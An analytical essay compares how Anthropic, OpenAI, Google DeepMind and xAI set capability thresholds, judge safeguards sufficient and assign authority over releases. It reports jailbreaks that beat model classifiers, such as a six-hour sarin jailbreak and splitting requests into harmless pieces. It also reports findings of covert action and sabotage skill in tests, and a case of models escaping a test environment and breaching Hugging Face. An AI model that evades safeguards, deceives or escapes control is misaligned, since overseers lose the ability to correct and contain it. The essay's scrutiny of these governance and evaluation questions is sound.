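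### xAI's numerical limits

xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 instead sets limits that anyone can check. For biological and chemical weapons, xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries. For loss of control, the system must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure.

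These limits are easy to apply. A system fails if it answers at least 50 of 1,000 restricted queries. Two evaluators using the same queries and settings should get nearly the same result, without having to decide what "meaningful" means.

But the answer rate measures how often a system refuses, so it reflects the system's safeguards rather than the model's capability. A weak model that answers 10% of the queries with useless advice fails the test, while a highly capable model passes if it answers only 4%, even if those answers are working instructions. An attacker can also reword a question and try again. If each rewording had an independent 1 in 20 chance of being answered, 14 attempts would give a better than even chance of getting an answer (1 − 0.95^14 ≈ 51%).

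The link to danger is even weaker for MASK. A model that lies in 49% of cases is within the limit, and the score does not show whether a model could escape human control or would try to. xAI's numbers would work well as a minimum standard for release, but they cannot replace a separate judgment of what the model can do.

### The case for judgment

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, also relied on evaluations specified in advance. The company gave them up a year later, saying that such tests could miss new risks or be more cautious than the real danger warranted. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that having the board approve them beforehand was impractical. OpenAI wants room to consider how sound a test's method was. Google expects "some level of subjective analysis" while the science of risk assessment is still developing.

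This argument is convincing against relying on any single test, since the questions may have leaked into the training data or every new model may get full marks. It is less convincing against having any fixed cut-offs, because a company could treat reaching a cut-off as crossing the threshold unless named experts overrule that result and write down why. OpenAI's indicative thresholds are already close to this, and would need only a rule that reaching one counts as a crossing by default.

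An obvious weakness of judgment is that the people who exercise it work for a company that wants to release the model. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* criticises Google for still relying on internal judgment with little accountability to outsiders. Anthropic concedes that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

### Asking the staff

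When Anthropic assessed Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, one of its thresholds was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. The models did so well on the company's automated research tests that the tests could no longer rule out this ability, so Anthropic asked its employees for their judgment.

For its *System Card* (2025) on Opus 4.5, Anthropic surveyed 18 of its staff, most of them among the heaviest users of its coding tool. None thought the model had crossed the threshold, although half said it had at least doubled their productivity. None of the 16 employees surveyed for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Opus 4.6 believed the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, even with better supporting software.

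The respondents knew the work and had used the model every day, so their opinion is more informative than a test that no longer distinguishes between models. But the sample was small. If 15% of such staff believed that the model had crossed the threshold, a random sample of 18 would still include none of them about 5% of the time (0.85^18). Anthropic also did not choose its sample at random, and the respondents knew that a yes could mean new restrictions on a product their employer wanted to sell.

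The answers about productivity also have little bearing on the present threshold, which concerns the abilities of AI systems.

In *Claude Opus 4.5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called keeping that model at ASL-3 "a non-trivial decision". In *Claude Opus 4.6*, he wrote that Anthropic was right to release the later model under ASL-3 but that the company's process "is breaking down" and could not be relied on for Opus 5.

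Anthropic rewrote its policy the same month and removed the entry-level threshold. The remaining threshold for automated research is much higher. It is met if a model can replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. Staff no longer have to answer a question they were struggling with, but the company loses an earlier warning. Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add thresholds that come sooner or are easier to measure.

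### Close calls in biology

Several decisions about CB-2, the threshold for new weapons, have been close. Anthropic revised the threshold's wording on 26 May 2026 to match the threat more closely, and had to apply the new wording within weeks. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 that June, Anthropic (2026) judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

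Anthropic responded to doubt differently in May 2025, when it could not rule out that Opus 4 had crossed a threshold and treated the model as if it had. Both decisions may have been right, because the doubt may have been greater in one case than in the other. But Anthropic has not published how much doubt triggers a precautionary designation, and an evaluator using the policy could have argued for either result.

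Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Mythos 5.1, also placed it below CB-2, with some uncertainty. Three weeks later, the company judged Opus 5.5 largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly and was no better on several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

The argument from weaknesses has the same logic as the 5% stage in the earlier example, and it is sound if an attacker cannot work around the weaknesses. That may not hold for CB-2, because the threshold concerns a well-funded team of trained scientists, who might make up for some of the model's failings themselves. Comparing the model with an earlier one saves time but carries over any uncertainty in the earlier verdict. Small differences also add up. If four successive models were each 10% better at a relevant task than the last, the fourth would be 46% better than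 the model they started from (1.1^4 ≈ 1.46).

The verdict on Opus 5.5 may have made little practical difference. Anthropic released the model with the expanded biological safeguards it already used for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, the general-use versions of its Mythos models. For models past CB-2, it likewise plans to extend its protections to more kinds of use.

On 9 November Anthropic released another pair, described in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). It made Fable available to all users, with strong safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and let organisations doing beneficial work in those fields apply for Mythos. Anthropic again judged that the underlying model had not crossed CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed but doubted that tests of this kind would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

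His doubt applies to any method that depends on gradual progress. An evaluator who finds the same weaknesses in release after release cannot tell from this whether the next model will lose them all at once. Google's alert thresholds have the same limitation, because a model could pass both lines between assessments without triggering an early warning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility of sudden changes in ability with scale among the limitations of its analysis of misaligned models.

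A wide safety margin would help, but no one knows how wide it should be. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer between its tests and dangerous levels of capability. The company dropped the figure in 2024 because it did not think the science of evaluation was mature enough to support one. Tests on the finished model could still catch a jump in capability before release, but they would come too late if the company's own researchers were already using the model.

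## Choosing safeguards and judging them sufficient

Once a model has crossed a threshold, or testing can no longer rule out that it has, staff must choose safeguards and someone must decide whether they are good enough. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all give useful guidance on choosing safeguards. But each company relies on a phrase such as "sufficiently minimize" or "adequate" to judge whether they are good enough, and none of the three frameworks gives a figure for how often a safeguard may fail.

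### What ASL-3 requires

Version 2.2 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, in force when Anthropic first activated ASL-3, divides the package into a deployment standard against misuse and a security standard against theft of the weights. For the deployment standard, Anthropic requires staff to:

- map the ways an attacker could misuse the system;
- build several layers of defence;
- have testers attack the system, which is known as red-teaming;
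- show that they can find and fix jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's restrictions) quickly;
- specify in advance what evidence would show that the risk is staying within the accepted range;
- set rules for giving trusted users a version with weaker safeguards;
- show that the same protection holds on partners' platforms.

Staff write up the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is enough, and must reapprove the safeguards at least once a year.

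The red-teaming requirement comes closest to a pass mark. Attackers with realistic resources must be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" information that greatly increases their ability to cause a catastrophe. In a footnote, Anthropic declines to fix the number of testing hours or the pass-fail criteria, because they should depend on the quality of monitoring and how fast staff can respond. That is reasonable, since a jailbreak that works for an afternoon is less dangerous than one that works for months. But two competent teams could still disagree about whether the safeguards pass. If a jailbreak gets answers to three out of ten dangerous questions, one team could say that it doesn't work consistently, while the other could say that an attacker may need only those three answers.

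People applying the framework would agree more often about security. Anthropic names the attackers that its security standard must stop, including criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies. It excludes state programmes that target the company specifically, as well as about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. It expects to need roughly 5–10% of its employees for security and related work, and it expects independent auditors to test a sample of the controls. An auditor can count staff and check access logs, but must still judge whether the model weights are "highly protected" overall.

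### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize"

OpenAI requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff list the plausible ways the harm could come about in the planned deployment and match each to a safeguard. They then choose how to measure how well the safeguard works and set a level it must reach. This procedure is sound and a team could follow it, but the team sets the required level itself, and the framework does not require anyone to approve that level before the results come in.

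For misuse, staff can argue that users cannot get dangerous help from the model, that monitoring will stop them in time, or that the people with access are trustworthy. One of these arguments is enough if it fully covers a route to harm. OpenAI lists safeguards that could support each argument, such as training the model to refuse, filtering its training data, and checking users' identities. It also suggests measurements, including the time taken to fix a known jailbreak and the number of accounts testers can open without detection. It warns staff not to treat the lists as a definitive checklist.

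The security controls are more definite. OpenAI requires all the listed practices for a High model, including multi-factor authentication and 24-hour on-call security staff, and two auditors would mostly agree on whether these are in place.

Staff could easily disagree about whether the misuse safeguards are sufficient. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary, called the High standard "super vague" and pointed out that "sufficiently minimizing" the risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger. The Safety Advisory Group also considers the risk from other companies' models, so its verdict on the same safeguards could change when a competitor releases a model.

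OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework doesn't settle how staff should judge whether safeguards are sufficient. It says OpenAI must bring risks within "acceptable levels" and, if they are too high, add measures until they are "sufficiently" minimised. It also usefully requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would stop holding. For instance, a team could write that its justification fails if a public jailbreak goes unfixed for a week. Staff could then recognise the failure when it happened.

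### Google's safety case review

Google added a safety case review to its framework in February 2025. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Staff build safeguards, test them against attack, and explain how they have reduced the risk from each Critical Capability Level the model has reached. A governance body must find the case adequate before general release. In September 2025, Google extended the review to large-scale internal use of models that reach its Critical Capability Levels for AI research.

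A safety case makes staff connect their evidence about different safeguards. Suppose a filter stops 95% of dangerous requests and the company bans an offending account within a day. A reviewer can then ask how many requests an attacker could send in that day, and whether the 5% that get through would be enough to build a weapon. A list of safeguards wouldn't prompt those questions. But reviewers have no published test of adequacy, so two competent review bodies could reach different verdicts on the same case.

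They also need to know which model the case covers. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes a February 2026 update to Google's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a public reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the earlier evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led Gallagher to suspect that Deep Think had already been running on the new model. If so, the safety evidence available to outsiders that week was for a different model.

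### Activating ASL-3

Anthropic activated ASL-3 on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. The evidence included a small trial in which people had up to two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Participants with only the internet scored 25% on average, and those who also had Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63%. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company couldn't rule out that the model was risky, but wasn't claiming to know that it was.

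Under version 2.2, that doubt was enough to require ASL-3. Anthropic also had to check whether Opus 4 needed ASL-4, the next level of protection, and concluded that it did not.

Anthropic had the safeguards nearly ready. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it warned that its next model might well need ASL-3. By then it had published research on its main new defence, constitutional classifiers. These are separate models that check users' prompts and the main model's answers, and can stop an answer partway through. Anthropic trains them on artificial examples generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content.

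Anthropic supplemented the classifiers with slower monitoring of past conversations and a reward of up to $25,000 for anyone who found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across many dangerous questions. It described more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access to the model weights. It also limited how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. They are a very large file, so a low limit gives security staff time to notice a theft. At 10 megabits a second, for example, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days.

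The classifiers used extra computing power and blocked some harmless questions. In Anthropic's research, an early version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7% and the share of ordinary conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. Anthropic planned exemptions for vetted customers. Eight days before the activation, Anthropic had edited the security standard's wording on insiders, and the resulting text did not cover the risk from employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

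Within days, Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research group, reported that a colleague had got round Opus 4's safeguards in six hours and obtained more than 15 pages of instructions for making sarin, a chemical weapon. The result was a poor test of Anthropic's new classifiers, which concentrated on biological weapons, but it was still embarrassing because the safety standard was meant to cover chemical weapons too.

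In January 2026, Anthropic introduced stronger classifiers that added only about 1% to computing costs. The company acknowledged that attackers could still beat its older classifiers by splitting a request into harmless-looking pieces or having the model disguise its answer. A month later, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute reported the first fully automated attack to produce universal jailbreaks against constitutional classifiers. The attack triggered many warnings while searching for a jailbreak, so a company could catch it by looking for patterns across queries.

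The activation worked as a procedure. Anthropic had a default for doubtful cases, named decision-makers, and safeguards it could switch on at launch. It is harder to say whether the safeguards remained sufficient afterwards. Staff reading the sarin report would have had to decide whether one successful attack was "consistent" and whether the instructions "greatly" increased an attacker's ability. The requirement to fix jailbreaks promptly gave them a more definite task.

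### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI first treated a model as High in biology in July 2025, with ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and carries out tasks for users. Like Anthropic, OpenAI did so as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It had prepared for months, releasing its o3 and o4-mini models in April with a monitor for dangerous biology questions and warning in June that it expected upcoming models to reach High.

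For ChatGPT agent, OpenAI used a two-tier monitor. A fast classifier picked out content about biology, and a slower reasoning model determined whether the answer was safe to show. OpenAI could therefore make the designation and release the product on the same day. It reused the design for cybersecurity seven months later, according to its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

### Six jailbreaks and a pass

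GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model released on 5 February 2026, was the first that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. Its system card includes enough data to show what the Safety Advisory Group accepted as sufficient protection against misuse.

OpenAI set the first tier of the monitor to catch at least 90% of content about cybersecurity. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, the second tier caught 88.8% of the model responses it should have flagged. If both rates held for the same traffic and the misses were independent, the two tiers together would catch about 80% of dangerous responses (0.90 × 0.888). About three in four of the second tier's flags in that test were false alarms (only 24.1% were correct).

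Testers then spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks against the second tier. They found six that worked on all the sample requests, or one for every 229 hours, and 14 that worked on most of them. The UK AI Security Institute found another in about ten hours. With up to 200 attempts at each request, it succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests.

OpenAI decided that the six jailbreaks should not block the release and said it would fix them. It argued that new ones would be hard to find, that its account monitoring could still catch people who used them, and that it could respond quickly to any that became public. The commentary *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* disagreed, arguing that if testers had found six, many more must exist, and that OpenAI was relying on inconvenience and a shortage of skilled attackers.

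OpenAI's argument is sound only if the company catches attackers before they do severe harm. The system card gives a reason to doubt that it will, because false alarms add to reviewers' work and can delay the discovery of a real attacker. A competent team could have followed the framework and either approved the release because several layers of safeguards remained or refused it because the most heavily tested layer kept failing.

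### The misalignment clause

The larger dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was about the danger from the model itself, since a model that is good at hacking might disable the controls on it while working inside the company. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" for "large-scale internal deployment" of models with High cyber capability, and refers staff to an appendix of examples.

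The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had rated the model High without applying these safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the allegation and OpenAI's reply. The law, SB 53, requires large developers to follow their own published frameworks.

OpenAI replied that its wording was ambiguous. In the same row, a column describing the risk says that models able to bypass OpenAI's controls could undermine its other protections "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction. OpenAI said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy.

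This reading has some merit. The safeguards are meant to reduce the risk in that column, and a model that cannot act alone for long may not pose that risk. The ambiguity also predates the complaint. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, published soon after the 2025 text, noted that the safeguards might apply only to models that also had long-range autonomy. But if an outside reader could see the problem then, OpenAI had ten months to fix it.

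The plain reading is stronger because the requirement itself contains no condition about autonomy. A separate entry in OpenAI's framework covers models that have long-range autonomy and are High in any category, and it lists requiring a safeguards report on misalignment as a "potential response". The cybersecurity clause would add little to that entry on OpenAI's reading, but both have a purpose on the Midas Project's reading, because cyber capability triggers the safeguards by itself and autonomy extends them to models that are High in biology or self-improvement. OpenAI's best reply is that the entry lists only a potential response, so the cybersecurity clause may have been needed to make it binding.

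### Had OpenAI ruled out autonomy?

Even on OpenAI's reading, staff had to know whether the model had long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted it had no robust evaluations or thresholds for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of tasks in a computer terminal. Its spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the result.

The other evidence was mixed. The security company Irregular reported in *Model Evaluation* that GPT-5.3-Codex completed none of its multi-stage attack scenarios and repeatedly lost track of its reasoning between stages, which supports OpenAI. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model still making progress on hard cyber tasks after tens of hours, and OpenAI itself wrote that the model's results in simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

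OpenAI assumed that the model had High cyber capability because it could not rule this out, but assumed that the model lacked autonomy even though it could not properly measure that either. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding* praised the first decision and argued that OpenAI should have applied the same rule to autonomy. That would have been consistent, although the framework does not require it.

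### What a member of staff could have concluded

A manager who opened the framework in early February while preparing the model for internal use would have found an unconditional requirement and, near it, an explanation that mentioned autonomy. Under the appendix on misalignment, one acceptable argument is that the model cannot act autonomously, if evaluations of long-range autonomy support this. The manager could have treated the safeguards as required and written a report making that argument.

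This would have exposed the real problem before release, because the report would have needed evaluations that OpenAI did not yet have. The manager could then have asked the Safety Advisory Group whether the substitutes were good enough. That group helped OpenAI reach its verdict on autonomy anyway, but OpenAI treated the clause as inapplicable and so avoided having to meet the standard for a safeguards report.

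OpenAI had been monitoring its internally used models for five months, which gave it some evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against the company's intentions. But OpenAI reviewed the models' actions only after they had happened, and it conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. If the clause did apply, the monitoring could not have satisfied it.

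The research group Apollo tested the model for deception and found low but nonzero rates of covert action. The model also outperformed human experts on Apollo's tests of sabotage skills. Apollo warned that such gains in skill weaken any safety argument that depends mainly on what a model cannot do.

A numerical rule might not have prevented the dispute, because people can also disagree about which models it applies to. A week after xAI set its limit of 50% dishonesty on the MASK benchmark, it released a coding model that scored 71.9%. According to Gallagher, xAI justified the release by saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

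### After the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's argument about autonomy became harder to use in July 2026, when two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, broke out of a test environment and breached Hugging Face. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, wrote that the models had reportedly operated on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Both readings of the clause lead to the same requirement for models like these.

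OpenAI has since described stronger protections outside the framework. In August, it introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to computing costs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity and needed stronger safeguards than earlier models. The 2025 framework has no list of safeguards for that level, so staff could not have chosen them from its text.

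Later that month, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it should require structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Because this requirement would apply whatever a model's cyber or autonomy rating, it would remove the question that caused the February dispute. But OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and was still working on a framework to turn its guidelines into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out protections for each stage of a model's life, with sandboxes during research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment.

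## Who decides, and who can overrule them

Executives make the final decision on whether a model's safeguards are good enough for release. Directors and trustees can review that decision, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI ordinarily needs their agreement first. If an evaluation team gets mixed results shortly before a planned launch, the next step depends on the company.

### Anthropic's approval chain

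Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft a Risk Report. Colleagues check the draft for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually asks trusted outsiders to review it too. The draft and comments then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any plans that depend on it. After approving the report, they must "promptly" share it with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that elects a majority of the directors.

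The board and the trust also receive the internal feedback, so a tester's written objection reaches them even if the chief executive and the RSO rejected it, but only after the decision. Those two officers could approve the report on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and inform the directors on Wednesday without breaking the rule.

These steps apply to the periodic report, but many releases fall between reports. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, for example, after the August report and well before the next one was due. The relevant instruction for such a release is in the RSO's list of duties, which includes "approving relevant model development or deployment decisions". Anthropic does not say in the policy who drafts the case, whether the chief executive must also sign, or when the directors hear about it. Version 2.2 was clearer because it required both the chief executive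 and the RSO to decide on the model's safeguards. Anthropic may still follow that procedure.

The Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is a single post, so staff know whom to ask. The RSO interprets the policy, makes sure the work under it has enough resources, checks major contracts against it and can propose changes to it. Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, one of its co-founders, in October 2024. Colleagues will find a co-founder hard to ignore, but a co-founder also has a large stake in the company's commercial success.

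The policy appears to require approval from both the chief executive and the RSO, so either can block a report. Anthropic has published no rule for what happens then. If the RSO objects to a launch, the launch presumably waits, but a chief executive who can replace the RSO can end the deadlock, and the policy does not specify who appoints or dismisses the RSO. Waiting also does little good if the company's researchers already use the model, because the policy does not require them to stop while the two disagree. The policy also does not provide a deputy for either of them.

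The trust receives regular briefings, can request an outside review of a Risk Report, and must approve the choice of reviewers. The policy does not explicitly give the trust or the board the power to reverse a release, though the board could presumably still order the chief executive to withdraw a model. The trust's strongest power is to elect different directors, but that is too slow to affect an imminent launch.

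### OpenAI's approval chain

At OpenAI, the evaluation team's report goes to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), whose members are leaders from different parts of the company. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also reviews the safeguards. Under the Preparedness Framework, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose something better. It should try to keep any further demands "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". Its recommendation goes to OpenAI Leadership, defined as "the CEO or a person designated by them", who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

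The framework is unusually clear about disagreements. If the SAG's members are divided, their chair decides. If the SAG and the leadership disagree, the leadership prevails. The leadership can also decide without hearing from the SAG, since OpenAI specifies that the group cannot "filibuster". The chief executive can therefore launch a model even if the SAG has asked for more time to test it.

If the leadership overruled the SAG, it would still have to conclude that a High model's safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. OpenAI also promises to publish its reasoning for major deployments, but the framework does not require it to disclose that the leadership overruled the group. Employees have a better chance of finding out, because they can request a summary of the group's recommendation, subject to limits on highly sensitive information.

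OpenAI's leadership appoints the chair and members of the SAG, and members serve one-year terms. OpenAI did not name them in the framework. In April 2025, the newsletter Obsolete reported that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at OpenAI for five years. Staff who need the group presumably know who is in it, but they may not know much else about the process. A former employee told the newsletter that details of safety procedures were kept in separate parts of the company and that "I could never really tell what we had promised".

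The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board is above the company's leadership and can review decisions and demand reports. Obsolete noted that Sam Altman, the chief executive, was an original member in May 2024. By September he had left the committee, and OpenAI had announced that Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor, would chair it. The change made the committee better able to judge the chief executive's decisions.

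The board can reverse a decision, a power that OpenAI states more plainly than Anthropic does. But the committee does not have to be told about a release in advance. If a company releases a model on Tuesday, and the committee meets and the board withdraws the model on Friday, users will have had it for three days. The company cannot undo what they did with it, or recover the weights if it published them.

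In an emergency, OpenAI staff can ask the SAG to handle a report urgently, and the chair should coordinate an immediate response with leadership. The framework sets no time limit for this and provides no deputy for the chair.

| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Stand-in | If people disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: draft the Risk Report | A group: subject-matter experts | Publication every three to six months | None named | Written comments go forward with the draft |
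| Anthropic: approve it | Two posts: chief executive and RSO | None | None named | No rule |
| Anthropic: inform the board and trust | The same two posts | "Promptly" after approval | None named | No explicit power to reverse |
| OpenAI: recommend | A group: the SAG | None, even on the fast track | None named for the chair | The chair decides |
| OpenAI: decide | One post: chief executive | None | Anyone the chief executive designates | The leadership prevails over the SAG |
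| OpenAI: oversee | A group: the board committee | None | None named | The board may reverse the decision |

The only stand-in that either document provides for is the chief executive's designee. This works if the chief executive has chosen someone before becoming unreachable. But OpenAI sets no qualifications for the designee, who could be the manager responsible for the launch.

The missing deadlines matter less at Anthropic than at OpenAI. A release at Anthropic has to wait for two signatures, so a slow signatory delays it. OpenAI's leadership can go ahead without the SAG, so if the review is slow, the release may happen without the SAG's advice.

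Outsiders have trouble telling how closely OpenAI follows its own decision process. When OpenAI announced in September 2026 that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release, it wrote "we believe" without saying who had made that judgment. The Safety Advisory Group may have recommended the release, or leadership may have approved it against the group's advice.

### Google DeepMind's councils

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework required "appropriate corporate governance bodies" to approve the plan for responding to a model that reached an alert threshold. It listed three councils as examples: the AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from very advanced AI; the Responsibility and Safety Council, which reviews projects against the company's AI principles; and the Trust & Compliance Council, which belongs to the parent company, Google.

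These were only examples, joined by "and/or", so a tester could not tell from that text which council had to approve a given plan, or whether more than one did. That version also had no deadline for the review and no rule for disagreements between councils.

Google's safety case rule has a better default than OpenAI's procedure because the launch should wait if the governance body has not approved the safety case by Tuesday. But Google's councils, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG), review their own employer's products.

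### Who can stop a release or a training run

Neither Anthropic's current policy nor OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives anyone below executive level the authority to stop a release. An Anthropic tester can object in the internal feedback, and an OpenAI tester can add a warning to the report for the Safety Advisory Group. The objection or warning might persuade an executive to delay the release, but the executive can disagree. Either company might still grant such authority internally.

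OpenAI has published one exception, the 30-minute rule of August 2026, which covers training runs and evaluations and is separate from the Preparedness Framework. Under this rule, OpenAI expects the teams it pages to pause an activity they cannot clear in time. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the rule more strongly, as calling for an immediate pause. An employee expected to pause a run must surely have permission to do so. But OpenAI hasn't said which team decides if security wants to stop and research does not, or whether an executive can overrule the pause.

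The technical means of stopping a model are more developed than the published rules about who may use them. OpenAI can halt a model's output in research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report. This saves little time if the person monitoring the model must first find a manager who may give the instruction.

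### Responsibility on paper

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, from May 2026, has a section that assigns responsibility to companies. OpenAI OpCo LLC must comply with California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, for models in the United States. OpenAI Ireland Limited provides the models in the European Union and must comply with the EU's code of practice. Its directors oversee the risks for EU purposes. Details of how OpenAI decides on deployments are in the Preparedness Framework instead.

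This is useful to a regulator who needs to know which company to investigate or fine, but it doesn't tell an evaluator who must approve a launch. The Preparedness Framework specifies who must approve it but doesn't mention the Irish directors. If the chief executive approves a model and the directors object, they may have the legal power to keep it out of Europe, because their company is the provider there. Neither document explains how they would use that power, or whether they must see the evidence before a European release.

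The newer document also places the Safety and Security Committee under the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the business. OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework before it reorganised in October 2025 into a foundation and a company with separate boards, so the framework's statement that "the Board" may reverse a decision needs updating to specify which board. The committee's position suggests that it is the foundation's board, but a safety manager shouldn't have to work that out during a dispute.

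### The preparedness team

In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. The team had assessed the risks from OpenAI's models and developed ways to reduce them, according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* and a day later added OpenAI's denial: "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." A spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The Financial Times had not withdrawn its story.

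In both accounts, senior staff look after separate subjects, but the accounts differ on whether those people still make up a team. Constantin wrote that no single team now had the whole picture. OpenAI's reply suggests that Jain has it, or at least that everyone with a part of it reports to her. The evaluations did continue after the reported break-up, since OpenAI reached its first conclusion about Astra's cyber ability about a week later.

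OpenAI's 2023 framework made the Preparedness team responsible for the technical work, maintaining the framework and reporting regularly to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG). The current version, from 2025, assigns nothing to a team of that name. It mentions only "our team" and an unnamed leader of the safety organisation, who oversees the framework together with the SAG.

That wording matched existing practice. The day OpenAI published it, Obsolete reported that the head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, had left the role weeks earlier and that several teams now shared the work. He had taken over less than a year before, when OpenAI reassigned his predecessor, Aleksander Mądry. The Frontier Governance Framework still names a Head of Preparedness as one of several people who may propose changes to it.

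The reorganisation therefore broke no rule in the current framework. If the 2023 text had still been in force and the Financial Times was right, the SAG would have been waiting for reports from a team that no longer existed. The current text avoids this problem by leaving the team out, but staff then have to look elsewhere to find out who must prepare the evidence. It would be better to name a post and say who inherits its duties, as nuclear plants do for the shift supervisor.

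Splitting the work by subject can also leave some risks with nobody in charge. The three subjects in OpenAI's statement are the three categories in which its framework sets thresholds. They do not include long-range autonomy, sandbagging or the undermining of safeguards, although these affect the danger in all three. OpenAI may have someone in charge of these too, but it did not mention anyone in the statement. The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex centered on long-range autonomy, so this work needs someone in charge as much as cybersecurity does.

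It is also unclear who now counts as the leader of the safety organisation. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety, was leaving in July as the company merged safety and research under a new vice-president. The vice-president was to run both sets of teams, according to *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026). Five weeks later, OpenAI called Jain the head of safety. If the duties the framework gives that leader belong to Jain, little has changed, but if they belong to the vice-president, the person who oversees the framework also manages the research it may delay.

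### Should executives have the last word?

There are good reasons to leave the final decision to executives. A board or a court can hold one person responsible for a release more easily than a committee whose members shared the decision. Executives also see more of the relevant facts than any evaluator, including security reports, legal advice and plans for the next model.

Executives can also act quickly. On 7 August, OpenAI announced a conclusion about Astra that it had reached the night before. Only executives can commit the money. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release. Forlini reported that this was the first time the company had paused development because of safety concerns. A safety committee could have recommended the pause, but it could not have made the rest of the company bear the cost.

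The main objection is that executives benefit from the release. CTech reported that OpenAI was preparing for a stock market listing that could value it at $1 trillion. A month's delay to a launch is also easier to notice than a disaster the delay prevented. The employees best placed to object depend on the leaders they would have to oppose, since OpenAI's leadership appoints its Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic's policy does not protect its Responsible Scaling Officer from dismissal.

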